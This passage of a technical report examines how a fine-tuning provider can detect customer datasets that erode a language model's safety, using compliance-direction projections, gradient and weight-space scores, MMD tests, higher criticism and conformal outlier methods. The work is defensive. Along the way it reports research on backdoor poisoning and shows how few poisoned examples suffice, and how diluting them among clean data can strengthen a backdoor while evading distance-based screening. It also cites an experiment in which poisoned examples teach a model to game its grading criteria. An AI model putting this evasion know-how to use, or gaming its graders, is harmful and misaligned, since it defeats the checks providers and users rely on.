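The first step finds the compliance direction. The method takes 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averages the hidden states over the tokens of each answer. At layer l, the compliance direction is

vₗ = (mean state for harmful answers) − (mean state for refusals).

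Both groups answer the same prompts, so differences in the requests cancel out.

The second step chooses a layer. For each layer, the method calculates

(variation between the groups) / (variation between the groups + variation within them),

measured along vₗ. A value near 1 means that compliant answers and refusals form two tight, well-separated groups. The highest value came at layer 14 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and at layer 19 in Qwen 2.5. This avoids training a separate model to check each layer.

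The third step scores the upload. For a prompt xᵢ with the customer's answer yᵢ and the model's own answer ŷᵢ, the compliance shift score is

cᵢ = v · [h(yᵢ) − h(ŷᵢ)],

where h is the average state over an answer's tokens at the chosen layer and v is the compliance direction scaled to length 1. A positive score means that the customer's answer lies further in the compliant direction than the model's own. To avoid having the model write its own answers, Zhang and colleagues replace h(ŷᵢ) with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

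They tested the score by fine-tuning models on the 1,000 highest-scoring or 1,000 lowest-scoring examples in a dataset. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on Dolly and tested on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of direct harmful requests. The model's ASR was 12.75% before fine-tuning and 37.00% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples.

| Ranking method | ASR after top 1,000 (%) | ASR after bottom 1,000 (%) |
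|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 91.00 | 2.00 |
| LARF | 81.50 | 9.50 |
| Gradient matching (He and colleagues) | 79.25 | 55.50 |
| Llama Guard 3, a moderation classifier | 82.50 | 66.75 |

The moderation classifier was surprisingly good at finding damaging examples, perhaps partly because some of Dolly's examples are mildly unsavoury, such as advice on faking a fever to skip school. But the examples it rated safest also did a lot of damage, more than random ones did. By contrast, fine-tuning on DataShield's lowest-scoring examples left the model safer than before. For a provider that wants to approve uploads with some confidence, identifying safe examples matters as much as identifying damaging ones.

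Brainstorming and open-ended questions were common among the high-scoring examples, which tended to have long answers. Most of the low-scoring examples were classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. The law firm's contract summaries resemble the low-scoring group, so this score would probably treat them as low-risk, even though a general distance would flag them. Data from a company that sells creative-writing help would score as more dangerous, and this evidence suggests that it might well be more dangerous.

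Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average score and its compliance, which is GPT-4's rating of how fully the answers in the data follow their prompts. The comparison separated acceptances from refusals, and for Alpaca and Dolly the "answers" were stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to". The correlation shows that the projection measures compliance, but not whether a dataset's average score predicts harm, because the comparison did not use the ASR of models trained on the data.

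### An average score is a difference of means

Averaging the score over an upload of m examples gives

(1/m) Σ cᵢ = v · (h̄ − ĥ),

where h̄ is the mean state for the customer's answers and ĥ the mean for the model's own. So the average is the difference between two means, measured along one direction.

DataShield's average is therefore closely related to the MMD. With the linear kernel k(a, b) = a · b, the MMD is the length of the difference between the means, ‖h̄ − ĥ‖. With the narrower kernel k(a, b) = (v · a)(v · b), it is |v · (h̄ − ĥ)|, which is the absolute value of DataShield's average and so lacks its sign.

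Suppose the law firm's answers differ from the model's by 3 units in style and subject and by 0 along the compliance direction. Another upload differs by the same 3 units and by 0.6 towards compliance. The linear MMD is 3.00 for the law firm and √(3² + 0.6²) = 3.06 for the other upload, so it barely distinguishes them. Measured only along the compliance direction, the differences are 0 and 0.6.

Reducing thousands of dimensions to one also helps with small uploads, since tests tend to lose power in high dimensions. But the provider can no longer detect every kind of difference in the embeddings, as a Gaussian kernel can. For example, if half the answers move towards compliance and half move equally far towards refusal, the average shift is zero.

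### Gradients and parameter drift

Projections can seem far removed from training, since they involve no change to the weights. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show how they relate to it. They start from an influence function, which uses gradients to estimate how giving one training example more weight would change the model. Instead of asking about its effect on one particular output, they ask about its effect on the model's activation along a direction v. They then simplify the formula in three steps:

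1. Ignore the curvature of the loss.
2. Ignore how the link between weights and hidden states varies from one input to another. This leaves v · ∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the hidden state.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the states for the training answer and for the model's own answer.

The result has the same form as DataShield's score, so the shift score is a rough estimate of how a training step would change compliance.

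The approximation saves a lot of time. For 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and a plain projection without the model's own answers took 57. The gradient methods took about 1,165 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the curvature term. The projections worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable when the two were only distantly related, as when training on mathematical mistakes made a model express malicious views. In some of these cases the plain projection failed entirely.

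The October 2026 study *Follow the Gradient* made it practical to compute gradients for very large datasets. Its method computes them only for the last four blocks of a model and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, it processed the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, or about 31 processor-seconds per 1,000 examples.

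The study then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers. It trained several models on the rest and measured their ASR under an automated jailbreak attack, averaged over three seeds:

| Model | All data (%) | Filtered by a language-model judge (%) | Filtered by gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
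| OLMo 2 1B | 48.3 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The abstract's "up to 22%" reduction is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The gain over a content judge shows that gradients carry extra information. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another.

Two other results are less encouraging for a provider. First, the filter removed about 40% of the examples in two collections of safety prompts, twice the overall rate, and one of the published removals is a plain refusal of an illegal request. The score compares examples only with unsafe answers, so it probably reacts partly to the subject of the request. Second, gradient similarity to harmful answers separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.865 in a Mistral model already trained on insecure code, but the AUC was 0.431,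 slightly worse than guessing, in the same model before that training. A provider screening an upload has only the earlier model, so it could not use this signal to detect insecure code before training.

The May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues compares gradients with directions in the space of the weights. To find a danger direction, they fine-tune a model on harmful data and subtract the original weights from the new ones. They find a safety direction the same way, after extra safety training. Their score, SQSD, takes the weight change from a single training step on an example and calculates

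Σ [u · d − u · s],

where the sum runs over the model's weight matrices, u is the change to a matrix scaled to length 1, and d and s are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also scaled. This table shows the ASR after training on each band of Dolly, with a danger direction from BeaverTails:

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
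| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. With the best rival score, it fell steadily in one of six.

Those results somewhat overstate how well SQSD would work in practice. SQSD calculates its training steps from partly tuned versions of the model, chosen because their safety is sensitive to small changes. Wang and colleagues sometimes chose another version when the most sensitive one's scores didn't consistently predict harm, but a provider would have to choose before seeing how much harm an upload does. With an insensitive starting point, the gap between the highest and lowest bands for Qwen3-8B and Dolly shrank from 69 to 37 points.

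Gradient scores can also measure answer length by accident. Without the scaling of u, short answers tended to get high SQSD scores, and the gap between bands fell to 13 points. DataShield instead tends to give high scores to long answers. Customers often fine-tune to make answers shorter or longer, so a provider should check that its score doesn't mostly measure length.

### The same data in different models

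DataShield's experiments also show how much the harm depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on uploads of 10,000 random Alpaca examples. On DirectHarm4, Llama 3's ASR rose from 12.75% to 23.75%, while Qwen 2.5's rose from 9.50% to 61.75%. With a model-independent embedding, both jobs would get the same verdict, so the provider would either be overcautious with Llama 3 or allow a large safety loss in Qwen 2.5.

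With only 1,000 random Alpaca examples, the order was reversed, with 36.75% for Llama 3 and 26.25% for Qwen 2.5, so one can't conclude that Qwen 2.5 is the more fragile model. The exact figures may also be unreliable, because the table of results for the larger uploads lists the same row of Dolly scores for both models, probably by mistake.

Using the target model's own hidden states lets the score vary between models, but the scores aren't on a common scale. A shift of 0.6 at layer 14 of Llama 3 may not mean the same as a shift of 0.6 at layer 19 of Qwen 2.5, so the provider would still need a separate threshold for each model.

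The other DataShield takes the opposite approach and looks for scores that one can reuse across models. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, published it in July. They embed each example with three source models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, using the three layers of each that most affect refusals. Instead of one direction, they find 16 that best describe safe answers and 16 that best describe unsafe ones. For a hidden state h and a set of directions U, the alignment is

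φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²,

the share of the state's squared length that lies within those directions. The risk score is the alignment with the unsafe set minus the alignment with the safe set, averaged over the three source models.

Wu and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of Alpaca and trained four models that had played no part in the scoring. The table shows the ASR on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests:

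| Target model | All data (%) | 20% removed at random (%) | Riskiest 20% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 76.0 | 70.2 | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 51.3 | 49.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.0 | 36.8 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31.1 | 29.3 | 11.5 |

Scoring about 14,000 Dolly examples took 64 minutes and did not require running the target model. The extra directions seem worthwhile, since replacing them with the difference between two mean vectors raised Qwen3-4B's ASR from 7.6% to 19.3% on another benchmark after training on Dolly. Scoring examples only by their alignment with the unsafe set did not help, as ASR was 37.8%, compared with 34.6% without filtering. Much of the benefit evidently comes from the safe reference, as it did in the optimal-transport experiments.

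The same examples can be the most harmful ones for several models and still damage some models far more than others. In the first column, final ASRs range from 31.1% to 76.0% on the same data, though part of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning. A provider can therefore use a shared score to choose which examples to remove, but not to determine whether a particular model would be safe if they stayed in.

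Wu and colleagues found that different source models ranked the examples quite differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. The rankings were much more similar at the extremes. On average, the riskiest fifths shared about two-thirds of their examples on Alpaca and three-fifths on Dolly, compared with the one-fifth expected by chance. A filter uses only the top of the ranking, whereas an average over the whole dataset would also include the examples that the models rank differently.

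### From scored examples to a test of the dataset

A provider can turn any of these scores into a test by averaging it over the upload and checking whether the average is unusually high. With DataShield's score and the model's real answers, the provider can get a p-value from the paired design, in which swapping yᵢ and ŷᵢ reverses the sign of cᵢ.

This test does not work with the shortcut that uses the last token of the prompt. The state at the end of a prompt differs from the state for an answer, so even an upload made entirely of the model's own answers might have an average well away from zero. That offset hardly affects the ranking of examples, but it matters for a test that uses zero as its baseline. The provider would have to generate the model's answers, perhaps for a random subset, or calibrate the average on whole datasets known to be harmless. SQSD and the July DataShield also lack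 a natural zero and need the same calibration.

Averaging discards the distribution of scores within the upload. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples score 5 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.10, the same as for an upload in which every example scores 0.10. The average of the highest 5% of scores differs, at 2.0 for the first upload and 0.10 for the second. A provider could also run an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on the scores themselves, which would respond to any change in their distribution.

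Testing only the extremes isn't enough either. When Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% from 10,000 Dolly examples, Llama 3's ASR after training fell only from 79.00% to 60.00%, still far above its original 12.75%. The remaining 80% was therefore enough to cause most of the harm. A sensible test would use both the average and a measure of the upper tail, with a correction for testing twice.

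The five-band experiments offer some support for using the average. Each band is effectively a small dataset, and the bands' average scores are in order by construction, so a steady fall in ASR means the average ranked them correctly. But bands of Dolly have much more in common than uploads from different customers. A more convincing experiment would score several dozen unrelated datasets, fine-tune the same model on each, and compare the average scores with the ASRs.

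An average also doesn't reflect the size of the upload. Random samples of 3,000 and 50,000 Alpaca examples have about the same average score, whatever the method. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on such samples, the larger one moved the weights about 12 units in the danger direction and left the model with a safety rating of −0.3 (higher is better). The smaller one moved them about 8 units and left a rating of 3.8.

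Harm also does not grow in proportion to this drift. In a run on 5,000 Dolly examples, the rating fell only from about 5 to 4 as the weights moved their first 6 units, then dropped below 1 even though the drift was slowing. Two uploads with the same average score could therefore differ in whether they cause this sharp drop, depending on how long the provider trains on them. A threshold that suits one model and one length of training may be far too lenient for a longer run.

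## How many examples does the test need?

A two-sample test becomes more sensitive as the upload grows, whichever embedding it uses. But adding harmless data to a mixed upload also dilutes the harmful examples. Whether the test can still detect them depends on how fast its statistical noise falls compared with the signal.

### The smallest share the MMD can detect

As before, let the upload follow P = (1 − ε)B + εH, with harmless examples from B and a share ε of harmful ones from H. Suppose for now that the provider has a reference set drawn from B itself. The harmful examples then move the upload's mean embedding by ε times the distance between H and B, so

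MMD²(P, B) = ε² MMD²(H, B).

Halving the share of harmful examples therefore cuts the signal to a quarter.

The noise falls more slowly than that. With n examples on each side and no real difference between them, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √8 κ/n. Here κ measures how much the similarity between two harmless examples varies, beyond what each example's average similarity explains. Under a normal approximation, a test with a 5% false alarm rate flags the upload if the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. It reaches half power when the true squared distance equals this threshold, because the estimate is then about as likely to fall above it as below:

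ε² MMD²(H, B) = 1.645 √8 κ / n.

The smallest detectable share is thus proportional to 1/√n, and the number of harmful examples it represents, εn, grows with √n.

Suppose MMD²(H, B) and κ are both 0.1, so that the standard deviation is 0.283/n. These two values are assumptions, not measurements.

| Examples on each side | Harmful examples for half power | Share of the upload | Harmful examples for 80% power |
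|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% | 84 |
| 10,000 | 216 | 2.2% | 265 |
| 100,000 | 682 | 0.7% | 839 |

The last column assumes that harmful examples do not add to the noise. Power changes quickly around these values. In an upload of 1,000 examples, the test would detect 10 harmful ones about 5% of the time (no better than its false alarm rate), 50 about 22% of the time, and 100 about 97% of the time.

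With other constants, the number of harmful examples needed would change but would still grow with the square root of the upload size. If the harmful examples were as far from the harmless ones as a Gaussian kernel allows, with a squared MMD of 2, half power would take 15, 48 and 153 harmful examples. With the noisier threshold assumed earlier for the law firm's summaries (0.020 at 50 examples), it would take 100, 316 and 1,000. A reference set much larger than the upload halves the noise, which lowers the table's figures to 48, 153 and 482.

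All of this is a best case, because the provider does not know B. If its reference set comes from another distribution R, then

μ(P) − μ(R) = [μ(B) − μ(R)] + ε[μ(H) − μ(B)],

and the first term is the benign shift. For a law firm at a distance of 0.17 from the reference set, the benign shift alone contributes 0.029 to the squared distance. If 68 of its 1,000 examples were harmful, they would contribute about 0.0005.

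Calibrating the test on whole harmless datasets accounts for the average benign shift, but customers still differ. Suppose the squared distances of harmless uploads have a standard deviation of 0.005 across customers, and the harmful examples pull in a direction unrelated to the benign shift. The test then reaches 50% power only when about 29% of the examples are harmful, however large the upload is, because more examples reduce sampling noise but not the differences between customers.

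### How few harmful examples are enough

Harm seems to depend more on the number of harmful examples than on their share of the dataset, which makes the square root matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when a trigger such as a particular phrase appears in the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

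They summarise the results with a fitted formula,

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k),

where k is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset. Setting the attack success rate (ASR) to 50% and solving for k gives about 17 poisoned examples in 1,000, 19 in 10,000 and 20 in 100,000. The corresponding figures for half power in the MMD illustration are 68, 216 and 682. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit similar data, so the exact counts are less reliable than the near-absence of growth.

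The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the model and the training settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, tuned through OpenAI's service, needed more than Llama before it complied reliably. A harmless backdoor that switched the model's answers to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate 16-fold on a 1,000-example dataset, the number needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20.

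A backdoored model still refuses harmful requests without the trigger, so these results do not measure general safety loss. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured that loss in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They added 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs to five task datasets and trained five chat models for one pass through each mixture. They counted how many of 700 harmful questions each model answered harmfully. The table shows results for two of the models, with the number of harmful examples the MMD would need for half power under the constants assumed above.

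| Customer's task | Clean examples | Qwen1.5-7B, 100 harmful (%) | Qwen1.5-7B, 500 harmful (%) | Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful (%) | Llama-2-7B, 500 harmful (%) | Needed for half power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 77,577 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 2.2 | 53.1 | 600 |
| Spotting AI-polished abstracts | 29,790 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 370 |
| Shell commands | 26,797 | 43.1 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 56.3 | 360 |
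| Chat summaries | 14,732 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 260 |
| Toxicity detection | 5,082 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 0.4 | 46.4 | 160 |

Without harmful examples, every rate was below 5% for Qwen and below 1% for Llama. In the database dataset, 100 harmful examples make up only 0.13% of the upload, but they did slightly more damage to Qwen than the same 100 did in a dataset one fifteenth the size. In the illustration, the MMD test would flag that upload 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a clean upload. With 500 harmful examples, all five models answered more than half of the harmful questions, and the test would flag the upload about 30% of the time.

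The number of harmful examples needed to weaken a model's safety varies by model, and 100 barely affected Llama-2-7B. It also depends on the customer's task, though the experiment does not explain why. Moderation removes some harmful examples but may leave enough to weaken safety. The best of five moderation tools that Yang and colleagues tried removed 1,108 of the 1,500 harmful pairs. Adding the other 392 to the database examples still gave harmful rates between 27.6% and 51.4%, depending on the model.

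In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) give a finer dose-response curve for smaller uploads. They trained a Llama-2-7B model on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics, and averaged three runs. The share of harmful answers was 2.1% with clean data, 10.7% when 5% of the examples were harmful, 15.6% at 10% and 27.9% at 25%. The curve is steepest at the start, where the MMD has the least power. When they held the share at 20% and enlarged the upload, the model became more harmful, which also suggests that the number of harmful examples matters. However, they trained for 20 passes, so each harmful example appeared 20 times.

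If k harmful examples are enough to do damage, the MMD test is more likely to miss them than catch them in any upload larger than about (k/2.16)² examples. That limit is 21 examples for k = 10, 86 for k = 20 and about 2,150 for k = 100.

### When clean data strengthen the effect

Diluting harmful examples can make them more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The resulting lists contained no German. Training the original model on 5,000 of them never made it answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

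They found a similar pattern with misbehaviour. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt asked a model to game its grading criteria, and the model did so. After training on 970 of these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of a 970-example dataset was poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt it was 4.5%, so an ordinary safety evaluation would have found little.

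Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the unusual behaviour, and training favours the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger show that the task is not responsible. In their model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n_c)],

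where nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000.

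This is a problem for any test based on distance. Adding the 100,000 clean lists reduced ε from 1 to 0.048, which would reduce the squared MMD from clean data by a factor of about 440, but the backdoor went from absent to strong. A provider that extracted the suspicious examples and ran a trial fine-tuning on those alone would also miss the backdoor.

The effect disappeared when the poisoned examples had no trigger, or when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen still needed about 500 poisoned ones. The language-model experiments used two small models. Clean data can also have the opposite effect if they contain the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that placing some clean answers under the triggering prompt reduced the unwanted behaviour in every set-up. This fits the regression, because such examples break the link between trigger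 and behaviour. A provider therefore can't assume that a low contamination fraction makes an upload safer.

### Counting extreme scores

The MMD gives rare examples little weight because it averages over the whole upload. If harmful examples stand out individually, a provider can detect them more easily by counting extreme scores. Suppose the provider gives each example a safety score, such as DataShield's compliance shift, and rescales the scores so that harmless examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that an upload of 10,000 examples contains ten harmful ones that score around 4. They raise the average by 0.004, less than half its sampling noise of 0.01. But only one harmless example in 10,000 scores above 3.72, so the provider would expect about one score that high in a harmless upload and would find about seven in this one.

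Higher criticism turns this into a test without fixing the cutoff in advance. Donoho and Jin (2004) developed it in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* from an idea of John Tukey's. In Tukey's example, a psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

The provider first gives each example a p-value, the probability that a harmless example would score at least as high. It sorts these from smallest to largest and calculates

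HC = max √n [i/n − p₍ᵢ₎] / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest p-value and the maximum runs over the smallest p-values, up to a chosen share of them. The fraction i/n is the share of examples with a p-value of p₍ᵢ₎ or less, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share that chance would produce. The denominator scales the gap by its noise. In the example, the cutoff at 3.72 gives about (7 − 1)/1 = 6. The provider can set the alarm threshold by simulating uploads with no harmful examples.

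Donoho and Jin worked out how far harmful examples must stand out for any test to find them. They assumed that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and harmful ones a normal distribution with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. They wrote the contamination fraction as ε = n^(−β) and the mean as μ = √(2r ln n). The detection boundary is then

- ρ(β) = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾
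- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1.

As n grows, the error rates of higher criticism fall to zero if r is above ρ(β), but every test becomes useless if r is below it. Higher criticism therefore succeeds wherever the best possible test would, and it can be run without knowing ε or μ.

The table below gives the boundary for an upload of 10,000 examples. The last column shows the mean score at which a test of the average would have 50% power at a 5% false alarm rate, assuming the provider knows the harmless mean exactly.

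| Harmful examples in 10,000 | β | Mean score at the boundary | Mean score needed by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.8 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

The boundary describes very large uploads, so a real test at this size would need somewhat higher scores. The advantage over the average is still large when harmful examples are rare, but at around √n harmful examples, or 100 here, the average does about as well.

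For relatively weak signals (r below ¼), the most informative cutoff is 2μ, twice the typical harmful score. Few harmful examples score that high, but harmless ones become rare even faster as scores rise.

The theory also covers scores that are not normally distributed. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes the general problem of detecting a mixture (1 − ε)F + εG, which has the same form as the contaminated upload. But higher criticism needs a single score for each example, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) describes it as unclear whether the method can perform as well on data with several dimensions. A provider must therefore reduce its embeddings to a score first, and the test will miss harmful examples that the score does not distinguish from harmless ones.

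### Comparing each example with a calibration set

The original higher criticism test also assumes that the provider knows the exact distribution of harmless examples' scores. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops tests that don't require this, but they assume that harmless scores are symmetric, which may not be true of safety scores. Conformal outlier tests replace the known distribution with a calibration set of N harmless examples. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version that computes each uploaded example's p-value from its rank among the calibration examples, just as a provider can rank a whole upload among harmless datasets.

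The provider can then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which examples to flag. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of harmless examples among those flagged. To keep this rate at or below α in an upload of m examples, the provider sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the first k examples. In the upload with ten harmful examples scoring around 4, the procedure would typically flag about six examples at a 10% false discovery rate, nearly all of them harmful. It also limits false alarms for whole datasets. If an upload has no harmful examples, every flag is false, so at most 10% of such uploads will have any flags. Unlike the MMD, the procedure gives the customer a list of examples to fix.

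It needs a lot of calibration data, though. Flagging six examples in 10,000 at that rate requires p-values of 0.00006 or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration examples, so N must be at least 16,666.

Every p-value in the upload depends on the same calibration set, so the p-values are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds, but that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one verdict on the whole batch, gives too many false alarms. If the upload is three times as large as the calibration set, the method's false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%, and they derive a correction for this. They also show that the guarantees hold only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas a provider might use the same one for years. With 100 calibration examples, a cutoff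 meant to flag 10% of harmless examples could well flag more than 15%. With 1,600, it is very unlikely to flag more than 12%.

Benign shift is again the larger problem. If the score reflects subject matter, most of the law firm's summaries could count as outliers, so the provider would need to check the score on datasets from customers in many fields.

### When no single example stands out

Methods that look for individual outliers fail when harm is spread thinly. Suppose all 500 examples in an upload score 0.3 standard deviations higher than harmless ones would. The provider would expect 0.5 scores above 3.09 standard deviations in 500 harmless examples and would find about 1.3, a difference too small to be evidence of harm. The average score, however, would be 6.7 standard errors above the harmless average. This case resembles the harmless-looking datasets that weaken safety. A test of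 the average or an MMD test with a suitable kernel does much better here. Higher criticism can still work if it includes p-values up to one half, since about 62% of the examples score above the harmless median.

In Donoho and Jin's theory, tests that use only the highest score or the false discovery rate are as good as higher criticism when fewer than about n^(1/4) of the n examples are harmful, which is ten in an upload of 10,000. With more harmful examples, these tests need a stronger signal from each one than higher criticism does.

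*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) presents a method for such cases. It uses the ranks of all the scores to test whether a batch contains outliers and to give a lower bound on their number, without identifying them. One of its component tests amounts to averaging the conformal p-values. That test is the most powerful rank test for a certain kind of weak signal, in which an outlier outscores an ordinary example two times out of three. In batches of 10,000 particle collisions, the method was much more informative than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A provider could, for example, use the lower bound to hold back any upload that probably contains more than 20 harmful examples.

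Even a collective test on scores misses patterns that appear only when examples are compared with each other, such as 500 requests that all ask for short lists. The MMD can detect these patterns, so the provider has reason to run both kinds of test.

### Measured detection rates and high dimensions

The most systematic measurements of how many examples the test needs come from images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing one class. They varied the share of altered images and the sample size, with the false alarm rate set to 5%. The table shows how often the MMD detected the change after an untrained neural network had reduced each image to 32 numbers.

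| Share altered | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 21% | 26% | 44% |
| 50% | 19% | 41% | 41% | 60% |
| 100% | 29% | 44% | 53% | 78% |

When 10% of the images were altered, the test needed 1,000 images to match the detection rate it had with 50 images that were all altered. That is 20 times as many, whereas the ε² formula predicts 100 times. But the table averages over alterations of very different strength, so it isn't a clean test of the formula. The test could easily detect some alterations from a handful of images and hardly ever detected others.

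In larger samples, separate tests on each output of an image classifier, corrected for multiple testing, worked at least as well as the MMD. They detected 10% contamination 54% of the time with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. A classifier trained to tell the two collections apart detected only 11% of changes with 50 images and 21% with 100. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection might suit 10% contamination better. None of their experiments used text, and a provider may care about contamination well below 10%.

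They also cite a 2015 result by Ramdas and colleagues that kernel tests lose power badly as the number of dimensions grows. In their own experiments with 100 images, the MMD detected 28% of changes when run on the raw pixels and 43% when run on the images reduced to 32 numbers.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the embeddings have d independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and two collections differ by δ in the mean of just one of them. With a linear kernel, the squared MMD is δ² whatever d is, but its noise under the null hypothesis is √(8d)/n, because every coordinate adds random variation. Half power then requires

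n = 1.645 √(8d) / δ².

For δ = 0.5, this is about 19 examples on each side in one dimension, 186 in 100 dimensions and 1,191 in 4,096, the length of a hidden state in Llama 3 8B. For a contaminated upload of fixed size, the test needs eight times as many harmful examples in 4,096 dimensions as in one. The loss of power is smaller for real embeddings because their coordinates are correlated, but the calculation shows how much power a provider can gain by testing along a few well-chosen directions.

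### Uploads of only tens of examples

An attacker cannot hide harmful examples among many harmless ones in a small upload. In the MMD illustration, the test reaches 50% power with 15 harmful examples in an upload of 50, or 7 in an upload of 10. With a much larger reference set, which also removes the limit on the smallest p-value, those numbers fall to 11 and 5. If all ten examples are harmful, as in the upload that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails, the test would detect them about 97% of the time, though a moderation classifier should catch those anyway. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor for such small samples.

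The test might be more useful for small uploads whose examples all look harmless but together weaken safety. These uploads have no dilution (ε = 1), so the number of examples needed for half power, a 50% chance of a flag, is 0.4655 divided by the squared MMD. That is 5 examples at a squared MMD of 0.1, 47 at 0.01 and 466 at 0.001. But benign shifts are undiluted too, so a law firm at an MMD of 0.17 would have a 50% chance of being flagged with just 16 summaries. With so few examples, the provider can't estimate much beyond one or two averages, so it would have to use other datasets to choose the direction to test in advance. It could also have a person read every example in an upload of 50, which is hardly possible with 50,000.

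### What larger uploads cost to test

Comparing every pair becomes difficult at around 100,000 examples on each side, because storing the roughly 20 billion similarities at four bytes each takes 80 gigabytes. The shuffles can reuse the stored values. Rabanser and colleagues ran kernel tests on at most 1,000 samples because of the computation required.

The obvious shortcuts lose much of the power that a large upload provides. If 682 of 100,000 examples are harmful, a random subset of 1,000 will contain about seven of them, but the test needs 68. The faster estimate that uses each example only once has noise of 0.283/√n instead of 0.283/n in the illustration. With 10,000 examples on each side, this estimate would need about 2,160 harmful examples to reach half power, instead of 216.

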